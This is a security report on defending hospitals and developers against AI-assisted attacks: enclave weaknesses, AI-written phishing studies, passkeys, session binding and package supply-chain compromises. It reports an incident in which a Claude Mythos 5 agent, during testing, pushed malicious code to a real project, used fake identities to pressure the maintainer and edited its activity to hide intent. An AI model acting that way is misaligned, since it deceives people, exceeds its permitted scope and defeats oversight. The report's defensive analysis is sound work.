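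A manufacturer can revoke a leaked key only if it knows about the leak, and a theft may go undetected. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) therefore proposes that users also check which organisation manages the machine. The organisation signs a list of its processors' identity numbers, and the user compares the number in the attestation with the list. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel offers something similar for its own chips, and AMD has a version for cloud providers.

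Suppose 500,000 servers can produce valid attestations. Without a list of accepted servers, an attacker needs the key from any one of them and can buy a server to take apart at home. If the hospital accepts only 200 named servers in a guarded building, the attacker has to get at one of those 200. Somebody could still tamper with a server before delivery, and Sakurai leaves organisations responsible for checking their suppliers.

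The list also requires some of the trust that enclaves were meant to make unnecessary, since the hospital now relies on the provider's honesty and physical security. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such checks anyway. They have few alternatives with existing hardware.

### The manufacturers' reply

Intel and AMD do not dispute the results. In Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the scope of its protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigations. A technical paper from Intel (2026) sets out what its customers should expect:

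| Attacker's aim | Using software | Using physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Read protected data | Protected | Partly protected |
| Change protected data | Protected | Unprotected, or partly protected in a stronger mode |
| Substitute an old copy of the data | Protected | Unprotected |

The partial protection against reading covers an attacker who sees the encrypted memory only once, for example after stealing a memory module, but not one who watches the memory change, as in the TEE.fail attack.

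Whether this exclusion is reasonable for cloud hosting depends on whom the customer fears. Neither another customer on the same server nor a remote intruder can open the server's case, and most of the provider's administrators also work remotely. If these are the hospital's main worries, the exclusion matters little.

It matters much more if the hospital does not trust the provider itself. Asad and colleagues note that users have to trust the cloud company as keeper of the hardware while distrusting it as operator of the software. That distinction works when a company has good physical security and one dishonest system administrator, but it fails if the company's management is dishonest or a government orders it to cooperate, because the same people then control both the software and the building. Customers who buy an enclave to protect data "even from the cloud provider itself", as KU Leuven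 puts it, therefore get less protection than they might expect.

A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it indefinitely, and the developer cannot change them as it could a stolen password. If a developer rents servers and sends the key for its encrypted weights to any machine that passes attestation, an attacker with a stolen attestation key could have the weights delivered to an unprotected computer. The equipment costs very little compared with the value of a leading model, so the main obstacle is getting physical access to the right server.

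A developer that keeps its weights in its own guarded data centre can make physical attacks difficult with locked racks, cameras and checks on staff. The enclave then mainly protects against remote intruders and administrators. If a rival or an unfriendly government controls the building, it can take as long as it likes with the hardware. Physical attack is then the most likely threat, and a product whose threat model excludes it should not be the weights' main protection.

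### Firmware flaws and remote AI attackers

A remote AI attacker cannot fit a circuit board to a server, though it could pay or deceive someone who can. It can also look for flaws in the firmware and processors that enclaves depend on. If it exploits a virtual machine monitor flaw like the one Mythos Preview found, it controls the host and could read every customer's data on an ordinary server. To read data inside an enclave, it would need a second exploit, so the enclave's protection depends largely on how hard that exploit is to find.

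Google has twice reviewed Intel's TDX for vulnerabilities, with Intel's help. Google Project Zero (2023) and Google Cloud reviewed the first version before its release and found ten confirmed vulnerabilities. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes a second review in 2025. By then Intel had added features such as moving a protected virtual machine to another server while it runs. The additions came to 34,862 lines of code, about three times the size of seL4.

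The second review found five more vulnerabilities. Four could leak confidential data from the TDX firmware, and one let a malicious host take over a protected virtual machine completely. The host could do this after the virtual machine had passed attestation, as CRN's *Intel* reports, so the hospital would have lost its records despite making every check correctly.

Swidowski and colleagues reviewed the code by hand, wrote their own test tools and used Google's AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, says that the team also reported 35 lesser weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements, and that Intel is considering using many of the same techniques. Gemini 2.5 Pro is well behind the models of late 2026, and Intel had already made the code public, so attackers can search it with stronger models too.

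Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers. Unlike the weakness in memory encryption, a firmware flaw can be patched. Attestation includes the firmware's security version, so the hospital can refuse to send records to a server that has not installed the fix. However, the reviewers could not examine one component that checks the machine's configuration, because they did not have its source code.

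Researchers have found similar problems in AMD's processors. *Mior* (2026), published in September, describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP that lets a malicious host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. TEE.fail and DDRop needed physical access to achieve these results. *SKYFALL*, another software attack, lets a host recover data from AMD's confidential virtual machines. Both software attacks assume that the attacker already controls the host, but enclaves are meant to protect data even then.

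Side channels are another route of attack. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host inferred sensitive data from how a protected program used memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on side channels. That is true in principle, but it leaves the work to the customer, and the hospital may have moved an ordinary program into the enclave to avoid rewriting it.

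### AI-assisted checks of chip designs

Developers can patch firmware, but a flaw in a processor's circuits may remain for as long as the chip is in use, so manufacturers have a strong reason to find flaws before production. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) surveys attempts to use language models for this. The models read design documents, list what needs protection, suggest possible attacks and write tests. Engineers then run the tests on a simulated chip, which guards against false reports of flaws.

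In one example, the researchers had AI agents examine the part of an open-source Nvidia AI accelerator design that receives requests to change the accelerator's settings and passes them on. The agents suspected that this part did not check whether the sender had permission, and wrote tests to find out. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached other parts of the accelerator without a permission check. The remaining request went to an unused address, where the test could not track it.

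The tests confirmed the same missing check 30 times, so they provide little evidence of how many different flaws the agents could find. The missing check may not be a vulnerability, because another part of the finished chip could block unauthorised requests first. Hasan and colleagues say this clearly and limit their conclusion to the part they tested. The work is useful mainly because it automates a slow process, from drawing up the first list of risks to producing a test that an engineer can repeat.

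Such checks would probably not have prevented the attacks of 2025. The designers knowingly accepted memory encryption that gave less protection against physical attacks in order to support more memory. A tool that compares a chip with its specification will not flag a weakness that the specification allows. An AI reviewer could still help if it were told to question the specification, for example by estimating how little an attack that the designers had excluded would cost.

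### Where enclaves still raise an attacker's costs

Enclaves are most useful on servers in guarded buildings, against attackers who work through software. An intruder who takes over the host also needs a working exploit for the enclave before they can copy every customer's memory, and the provider may detect them while they look for one. A curious administrator, who could previously read the data with a few commands, would now need the skills of an attacker and would run the same risk of detection.

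Cryptographic keys are especially suitable for enclaves, because they are small and the program that uses them can be small too. A company could put its signing key in an enclave with a program that only signs files, rather than with a whole web server. The smaller program has fewer flaws for an AI attacker to find, and programmers can realistically write it to resist side channels. An intruder on the host might still trick the program into signing something, but would have trouble stealing the key.

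Enclaves are poorly suited to networks that let anyone join with their own hardware. A participant owns the server, can work on it in private for months and may profit directly from breaking it. WireTap recommends against admitting arbitrary machines as trusted members on attestation alone, and the later attacks support this advice.

A customer can also limit how much a single break exposes. Secret Network gave every enclave on its network the same master key, so Chuang and colleagues could threaten the whole network's privacy by breaking just one. The hospital could instead encrypt each day's records under a different key and release only that day's key to the server. An attacker who broke into the enclave for one day would then get one day's records instead of a year's.

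## Passkeys against AI-written phishing

Phishing messages try to get people to type their passwords into an attacker's website, usually by appearing to come from somebody they trust. An enclave does not protect a hospital whose administrator does this. An attacker with a working login does not need to exploit a software flaw, and a stolen developer login may let them publish malicious software in the developer's name. Spear phishing, which tailors each message to its recipient, used to take so much work that attackers saved it for valuable targets.

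### Click rates for AI-written email

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested phishing emails on 101 participants in four groups. Its language-model tool gathered information about each target, built a profile and wrote the email. The fully automated emails got 54% of recipients to click a link, the same rate as emails written by human experts. The rate was 56% for AI emails with some human involvement and 12% for arbitrary phishing emails.

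The study had only about 25 people per group on average, so one click changes a group's click rate by four percentage points. It can't show that AI exactly matches experts, but the gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be luck. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), estimates that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

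*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, much larger test at a German university with 7,741 employees. The test started with only staff email addresses. Software searched the web for each address, and small, freely available models wrote a profile and an email based on it. For comparison, a security researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each, and other staff received one of two generic emails.

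| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the first row because it divides by the number of emails sent. Each of these emails cost about three cents and took 45 seconds of computing time.

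Czybik and colleagues probably overestimate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. They sent personalised emails only to staff with information about them online, but sent most of the generic emails to staff without any. They also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the group. The click rate for personalised emails was roughly double the rate among those 600 people.

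In other ways the study may understate the danger. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, and the researchers avoided the more capable commercial models. The 24.2% for handwritten emails, though based on only 99 of them, suggests how much models could still improve. More encouragingly, the staff with the most public information clicked least. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles into vaguer emails, but better models may not do this.

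Filters offer limited help. When the researchers tested the university's commercial spam filter, it flagged one of 3,949 emails. Language models can do better. In a test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms. But if a filter missed 3% of the 3,310 personalised emails sent to the university, about 100 would still arrive, and at a 10% click rate about ten people would click. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of the team work, advises organisations to assume that attackers will take over some accounts.

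### Voice and video impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, it received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the centre that year. Most of the AI total came from investment scams, and the recorded losses from faked voices and video were much smaller:

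- Scammers who posed as a relative or friend in an emergency took more than $5 million, as SecureWorld's *FBI* reports.
- Faked voices and video in online job interviews led to losses of about $13 million.
- AI-written emails and cloned voices cost businesses more than $30 million in email fraud, in which a criminal typically poses as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment. This is about 1% of the $3 billion that IC3 records for that crime.

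The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, and victims can only report AI that they recognise. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* goes further and treats AI's small share of investment losses as a sign that most victims don't notice the AI. That may be right, but the share would also be small if most of these scams still didn't use AI.

The $13 million figure doesn't measure the full importance of the job interviews, because the impostors often want access to the employer's network. An impostor who is hired gets a genuine login from the company, which no login technology can prevent.

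### How a passkey works

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of signature keys. Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026), in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, describe how a website and a device use one. Suppose a customer sets up a passkey for a bank on a phone:

1. The phone creates a new key pair for the bank's website alone. It stores the private key and sends the bank the public key.
2. When the customer next logs in, the bank sends a challenge, a fresh random number.
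3. The browser passes the challenge to the phone's passkey software, along with the address of the website it is connected to.
4. The customer approves the login with a fingerprint or PIN, which the phone checks without sending it anywhere.
5. The phone signs the challenge together with the address.
6. The bank uses the public key to check the signature. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

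An eavesdropper who records the signature can't reuse it, because the next login has a different challenge. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly, works the same way and keeps the private key inside itself.

With passkeys, the bank stores public keys instead of passwords. A thief who steals the public keys cannot log in unless someone can calculate the private keys from them. Most passkeys still use older signature methods that post-quantum ones are due to replace, so websites, browsers and devices will have to support the new methods. Customers can create a new passkey in seconds, but a hardware key that cannot accept a new algorithm will need replacing.

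### A look-alike website

Suppose an AI-written email sends the customer to a perfect copy of the bank's website, at an address with a zero in place of the letter "o". The customer is convinced. The fake site gets a genuine challenge from the real bank and passes it to the customer's browser.

The browser then looks for a passkey that belongs to the misspelt address. There isn't one, so the phone has nothing to sign with. Even if it did sign, the signed data would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it. A deceived customer can't give the private key away either, because they never see it and so can't type it in or read it out to a caller.

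Passwords and one-time codes fail here because nothing in them depends on the website where the customer enters them:

| Login method | What a deceived customer gives the fake site |
|---|---|
| Password | A login that works until the customer changes it |
| Password and one-time code | One login, if the attacker forwards the code before it expires |
| Passkey | Nothing that the real bank will accept |

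A human attacker used to have to be ready to enter a stolen code before it expired after 30 seconds. Software can forward the code in under a second, so the time limit is the kind of friction that Carlini and colleagues expect to weaken. A passkey's address check, by contrast, is a hard barrier. Even if a better model raised the click rate from 10% to 50%, the additional people who clicked would still have no usable passkey login to give away.

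### Passwords as a fallback

*An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* (Berladskyy and Aßmuth, 2026) reviews known attacks on passkeys and adds new ones. It concludes that the claim that passkeys resist phishing "largely holds true". Most of the attacks require malware on the victim's device. One instead requires the attacker to be within Bluetooth range, so an AI agent on a distant server could not carry it out alone.

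They rate only two of the attacks as easy, and both depend on a website that still accepts passwords. In the first, a fake site leaves out the passkey option, or reports that it isn't working, and asks for the password, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat the customer's passkey. The attacker can target the weaker login method, just as a forger can target the weaker half of a hybrid signature that needs only one valid half.

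In the second, an attacker logs in with a stolen password and adds their own passkey to the account. If the customer later changes the password, the attacker's passkey still works. Anyone recovering a hijacked account should also check its list of passkeys and remove any they don't recognise.

The full remedy is to switch off passwords for people who have passkeys, but websites worry about locking customers out. A partial remedy is to treat password logins to these accounts as suspicious and delay any important changes. Habit also gives some protection, since a customer who hasn't typed a password for a year may wonder why the bank is suddenly asking for one.

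### Account recovery

People lose the phones that hold their passkeys, so every website needs some other way to let them back in. Many employers use a help desk for this. An attacker who persuades the help desk to reset an employee's account can set up a new login without the old passkey. A cloned voice makes the attacker more convincing, and an AI attacker could call a hundred help desks in a day.

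In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, surveyed 1,400 managers at organisations with at least 500 employees. According to its report, *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 89% were confident they could restore access for an employee who had lost a passkey. That is reassuring about lockouts, but preventing impostors from using the recovery process is harder than restoring access for real employees.

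The survey also asked the confident managers why they were confident. At 40% of their organisations, a manager or colleague vouches for the employee, which works well in person but less well over a phone or video call. At 41%, employees register more than one passkey or device. This is safer against impersonation, because an employee who loses one can log in with the other and nobody has to judge whether a voice is genuine.

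Another way to avoid the help desk is to copy passkeys between a person's devices through encrypted cloud storage, as Apple and Google do. A customer who loses a phone can then restore the passkeys on a new one. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) finds that the security of synced passkeys depends mainly on the company that stores them. An attacker who got through that company's recovery process might obtain the passkeys for dozens of websites at once.

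A passkey that never leaves one device avoids this risk, but an owner who loses the device has to go back to the help desk. For most people a synced passkey is probably the better choice, since they are more likely to lose a phone than to attract an attacker who can defeat Apple's or Google's checks. A hospital administrator could reasonably use two hardware keys instead and keep the spare in a safe.

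### Stolen sessions

After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that identifies the user so they don't have to log in again on every page. Anyone who copies the cookie can use the account, however strong the login was. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how criminals use malware such as LummaC2 to collect cookies from infected computers, often to sell them. Once such malware is running, no software on the computer can reliably stop it from copying cookies.

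Google's answer makes the copied cookie useless on other computers. At login, the computer's security chip creates a key pair for that session, and the private key never leaves the chip. The website issues cookies that expire quickly. To get a new one, the browser has to prove that it still has access to the key, which a thief with only the cookie can't do.

If the old cookie lasted 30 days and the new one lasts ten minutes, a thief can use a stolen cookie for ten minutes at most. An automated attacker could still download many emails or change the recovery phone number in that time. A website should therefore ask for a fresh passkey signature before important changes, even from someone already logged in.

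Google (2026) reports a "significant reduction" in session theft where it has used the system, but gives no figure. Chrome has supported it on Windows since April, with Macs to follow. In May, it became the default on Windows for users of Google Workspace, the company's office software (*Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, 2026). Other websites have to add support themselves. Each session has its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track people across sites.

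### Malware on the device

Binding a session to a device doesn't help while the attacker controls that device. Malware can wait for the user to log in and then act through the user's browser, where the security chip will renew the cookies as usual.

Berladskyy and Aßmuth built two attacks, both of which required control of software on the victim's computer. In one, they altered the program that creates passkeys so that it produced keys they already knew. In the other, they changed which certificates the browser trusted so that it accepted a fake site under the real site's address. The passkey's address check then passed because the browser reported the real address while connected to the fake site.

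A hardware key would stop the first of these attacks because it creates the cryptographic keys itself. An employer can insist on one by requiring an attestation, here a certificate showing which kind of device made the key. The second attack is harder to stop at login because even a hardware key relies on the browser to report the website's address. Protection then depends on using memory protection and isolation to keep malware off the computer or confine it to one part.

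### Passkey use in 2026

The FIDO Alliance counts five billion passkeys in active use. In its survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries, 75% had set up at least one. The alliance promotes passkeys and surveyed people online, so the share among all adults is probably lower. Other measurements show that people still log in with passwords most of the time.

*Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from Dashlane, a password manager company. Passkeys accounted for 28% of its users' logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who pay attention to their passwords may well adopt passkeys sooner than others, so these shares could be too high for the general public.

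Many websites don't offer passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry looked for them on the 100,000 most popular sites, using a list from March 2025, and found them on 9,397, though they couldn't reach about a fifth of the sites. Many of the 9,397 had no passkeys of their own but let visitors log in through a company that supports them, such as Google. Even among the largest services, one in four, including Netflix and Spotify, still lacked passkeys in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Website shames companies for not offering passkeys* (2026).

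Governments and companies are still adding passkeys. In September the UK began to offer them for GOV.UK One Login, its shared login for public services, which has more than 23 million users (Jadhav, *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login*, 2026). The Japanese internet company LY Corporation has set a deadline of spring 2027 for Yahoo Japan's users to switch to passkeys, which Muncaster describes as a rare step.

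These figures count passkeys that people can create or use. They don't show how many accounts have stopped accepting passwords, which matters more for security because of the fallback problem. The workplace figures come closest. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 68% of organisations were using, introducing or testing passkeys for their staff, but only 30% had made them the main way to log in. Most employees (57%) still used a password, with or without a one-time code or a prompt on their phone. Those organisations could first stop accepting passwords from administrators and help-desk staff, whose accounts can often reset everybody else's.

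## Software signing and the package attacks of 2025 and 2026

In a supply-chain attack, an attacker who takes over the release system of a popular program can reach everyone who installs the next version. By comparison, an attacker who takes over a help-desk account can reset the logins of one organisation.

Most modern software consists largely of packages, ready-made pieces of code that other people publish in public registries. JavaScript programmers mostly use a registry called npm, and Python programmers use PyPI. A hospital's booking website might contain hundreds of packages that its programmers have never heard of, because each package they choose brings in others it needs. Nobody at the hospital can read all that code. Signatures are supposed to at least ensure that it comes from the right people and that nobody altered it on the way.

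### From source code to installation

Suppose the booking website uses a small package that formats dates. Two volunteers maintain it on GitHub. One writes a change and the other reviews it. An automated pipeline on a build service then tests the code, turns it into a package and uploads it to the registry. The hospital's server downloads the new version that night.

In traditional code signing, the publisher uses a secret key to sign every finished package. Keeping that key safe for years is difficult. Volunteers lose keys or leave copies on old laptops, and users have to work out which public key is the right one.

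Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. For each release, the pipeline creates a new key pair and proves its identity to Sigstore with a temporary token. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the public key to that identity, such as the release workflow of the date project. The pipeline signs the package and deletes the secret key, so an attacker who breaks in later cannot steal it.

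The hospital may check the signature long after the certificate has expired, so Sigstore records each signature and its time in a public log. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. To confirm that an entry is in the log, a user needs only one hash per level, or 20 hashes for about a million entries (2^20) and 30 for about a billion. The volunteers can also watch the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

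Provenance is a signed record of how a package was built. It shows where the package came from, which a signature on the finished package does not. The main framework for these records, SLSA (2026), defines levels of assurance. At Build Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing each other or accessing its signing credentials.

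Each record on the date package's journey supports a fairly narrow conclusion:

| Step | What a valid record shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer signs the change | Someone with the volunteer's key approved exactly this code | Whether that person was the volunteer, and whether the code is harmless |
| The other volunteer approves it | Which accounts approved it and which review rules applied | Whether the reviewer understood it |
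| The pipeline builds the package | Which service, source and workflow produced it | Whether other code interfered with the build |
| The registry publishes it | An account or workflow with permission uploaded this file | How the uploader got that permission |
| The hospital's server checks it | Nobody has changed the file since the signing | Whether the file is safe to run |

The records also help only if somebody checks them. Installation tools normally confirm that a download matches the registry's copy, but by default they still install packages that lack provenance.

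### Shai-Hulud, September 2025

Shai-Hulud was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It searched an infected developer's computer for passwords and access tokens, posted them publicly, and used any npm token it found to add itself to that developer's other packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages in September 2025, and a second wave followed in November. Investigators suspected that the worm first got in through phishing messages to package maintainers, which passkeys would have made less effective.

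npm accepted uploads from anyone with a valid token, so the worm did not need to forge a signature. Provenance records were optional, so users usually installed packages that lacked them.

The same gap appeared when attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a widely used JavaScript package. AutoDoc Security Notes' *Last week I told you to check provenance* (2026) points out that the malicious versions lacked the provenance that genuine releases carry, so a user who required provenance would have been safe.

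Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks thought, with moderate confidence, that a language model had helped write one of Shai-Hulud's scripts. They based this on the script's comments and emojis, which are fairly weak evidence.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a free Python package that connects programs to AI models from many companies. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, which blocked them after about 40 minutes. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware collected database passwords, cloud keys and other secrets.

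A popular package can reach many computers in 40 minutes. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM is usually downloaded over 95 million times a month, or about 2,200 times a minute. At that rate, people and automated systems would download about 88,000 copies in 40 minutes, though many of them specify an older version. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-written summary, puts the impact at over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines, though fewer may have lost secrets.

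The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security tool that LiteLLM's pipeline used to scan software for known flaws. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that the pipeline fetched the newest version of Trivy every time it ran. When attackers released a malicious version, the pipeline installed it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) adds that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which also contained permanent publishing credentials. Trivy could therefore read credentials it did not need. PyPI's advisory, which Openwall reproduced, also attributes the compromise to a token exposed through Trivy.

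LiteLLM was not using signing when attackers bypassed its official pipeline and uploaded malicious code straight to PyPI. The code never appeared in LiteLLM's public source. The company began signing its Docker images, which are ready-to-run bundles of the program, only after the attack. People who used the official images were not affected, because those images specify exact versions of the packages inside them.

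AI tools helped spread the malware and identify it. Tan reports that at several companies, AI coding assistants with permission to install software downloaded the tampered version on their own. The attack was discovered after a developer's computer ran out of memory and the developer's team used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help trace the cause.

### TanStack, May 2026

TanStack is a family of free JavaScript packages for building websites. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 of its packages in six minutes, as InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports. The campaign, which researchers named Mini Shai-Hulud, reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. It also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, though outside investigators found no evidence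 that anyone had altered the code the company delivers to users.

All 84 malicious TanStack versions carried valid provenance. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source project, and one of TanStack's workflows ran these proposals with too much trust. This let the attackers tamper with files that the release build later reused, and take over that build's temporary identity. Sigstore accepted the identity because it was genuine, so the attackers did not have to break Sigstore or forge anything. The resulting records correctly named TanStack's source, build service and release workflow. GitLab's advisory describes malware published "under a trusted identity".

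Several reports stated that the packages had met SLSA's Level 3, which would count against the framework. The SLSA project replies that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that isolation between builds would have blocked this attack. The project is defending its own work, but its answer can be checked against the Level 3 requirements. These forbid a build from planting files in another build's store, reaching the platform's secrets or influencing a later build, and the attackers did all three. The project also concedes that the original mistake, running outsiders' code with too much trust, is outside the framework's scope. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal other credentials, whatever level the builds reached.

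A much simpler check, an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, might have limited the damage. Both of the runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's own tests detected a problem, but by then the attackers had already used the stolen identity. The alert would have pointed to the attack within minutes.

### LiteLLM again, October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists isolated security scans and tests, temporary publishing credentials and signed images, which were sensible responses to what had gone wrong. LiteLLM said that the pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version on 21 October.

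*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone put a file containing a master key in a public repository. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and recorded that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days later, an attacker used the key to enter an experimental system in which AI agents proposed code changes. That system held a token with owner-level access to LiteLLM's entire GitHub organisation. GitHub treated the token as already logged in, so the attacker faced no further login check.

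The attacker then obtained two engineers' tokens and tried to redirect the release system to malicious code. Strict review rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's powers to override them. The attacker then started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports cloud security company Wiz's estimate that the compromised LiteLLM package was downloaded about 49,000 times. It stayed on PyPI for about two hours. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models the logins could access. Criminals run AI services on such accounts and leave the owners to pay. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

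The attackers therefore got in through an AI agent system, and free use of AI models was probably part of what they gained. But there appears to be no public evidence that an AI agent planned or carried out any of these four attacks, which needed only stolen tokens and careless settings.

### Mythos 5 and the fake contributors

In July 2026, an AI agent attempted a supply-chain attack by itself. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

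The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI cannot say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that its targets were real. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour severe.

A signature would not have helped the maintainer. A signature on the agent's submission would have correctly shown which account the code came from, but not that the same agent controlled the other accounts or why it wanted the code accepted.

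People have succeeded with a similar scheme. In 2024 a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, compression software that most versions of Linux use. A contributor calling themselves Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the maintainer's trust, while other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and signed the malicious releases with a legitimate key. Building trust this way takes a person a lot of time, but an AI attacker could keep up the same friendly correspondence with a hundred projects at once.

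### Hardware keys, approvals and rebuilding

The four proposed remedies protect different parts of the process. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each would have protected users if the registry or the user's installer had enforced it.

| Remedy | Shai-Hulud | LiteLLM, March | TanStack | LiteLLM, October | Malicious contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key in hardware | Probably | Yes | No | No | No |
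| Second approval on a separate device | Probably | Yes | Probably | Only if the owner's account could not remove the rule | Only if a reviewer spots the problem |
| Comparison with an independent rebuild | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Waiting a day before installing | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if someone finds it in time |

**Keys in hardware.** The stolen PyPI credentials would have been useless in March if PyPI had also required a signature from a key locked in a security chip. As with session cookies, the chip does not help when the attacker controls the system that is allowed to use it. That is in effect what happened with both TanStack and LiteLLM's October release.

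In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with the temporary keys that Sigstore supports. This leaves no stored signing key to steal, and a temporary key leaked in May would have been useless by October. The change gives little protection against an automated attacker who is present during a release, since the TanStack attackers needed only six minutes.

**Several approvers.** Before October, a LiteLLM release normally needed an authorised engineer to start it and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to speed up releases, so that any two engineers were enough. The attacker had both engineers' tokens. Requiring two approvals protects much less than it seems to when one intruder can get both from the same place.

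Jensen and Wang add that someone with the owner's token could also have switched off the original rule. It would therefore be safer for the registry to enforce the second approval, on a device that shows the approver which release they are approving. Projects with only one maintainer would first have to find a second person they trust. That carries its own risk, because the backdoor in XZ Utils was added by a co-maintainer who had gained the original maintainer's trust.

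**Reproducible builds.** A build is reproducible if the same source code always produces the same file, bit for bit. Somebody outside the project can then build the package and compare its hash with that of the published version. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as tools writing the current time into the file or processing files in a different order. Programmers have to remove these differences before a mismatch suggests tampering.

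The work is worthwhile because the comparison catches attacks that pass every signature check. A clean rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have included the tampered files, so its hashes would have differed from those of the published packages. After March, LiteLLM did a simpler version of this check by hand, comparing 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source code and finding that they matched.

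Rebuilding a package does not help if its source already contains the malicious code, as Mythos 5 intended, because the rebuilt package will contain it too. The project's reviewers are then the main safeguard. AISI notes that in several cases human vigilance stopped the attempt, rather than any technical barrier.

### Delays and urgent patches

The simplest remedy is to wait before adopting new package versions. After the March attack, LiteLLM planned a cooling-off period for new versions of the packages its own pipeline uses. Waiting one day would have protected users from both malicious LiteLLM releases, because PyPI stopped distributing them within about two hours. It would not have helped against the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

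Delaying installation of a new version helps only if somebody examines it in the meantime. Security companies already scan new packages automatically, and AI models should improve this scanning. A delay also gives time for independent rebuilds, few of which could be ready within the 40 minutes that the March packages were available.

But the hospital also needs to install genuine fixes quickly, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw within a week of its disclosure. Waiting 30 days to install every update would keep out most malicious packages but leave the hospital open to attacks on publicly known flaws.

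LiteLLM's users faced serious security flaws and a malicious release within weeks. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how researchers at Wiz used Claude Code to search LiteLLM's code and found serious flaws, including one that attackers could exploit on hundreds of servers open to the internet. On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to patch immediately. Six days later, the newest version was malware. Users who installed every release immediately would have got the fix and then the malware. Always waiting a month would have avoided the malware but delayed the fix.

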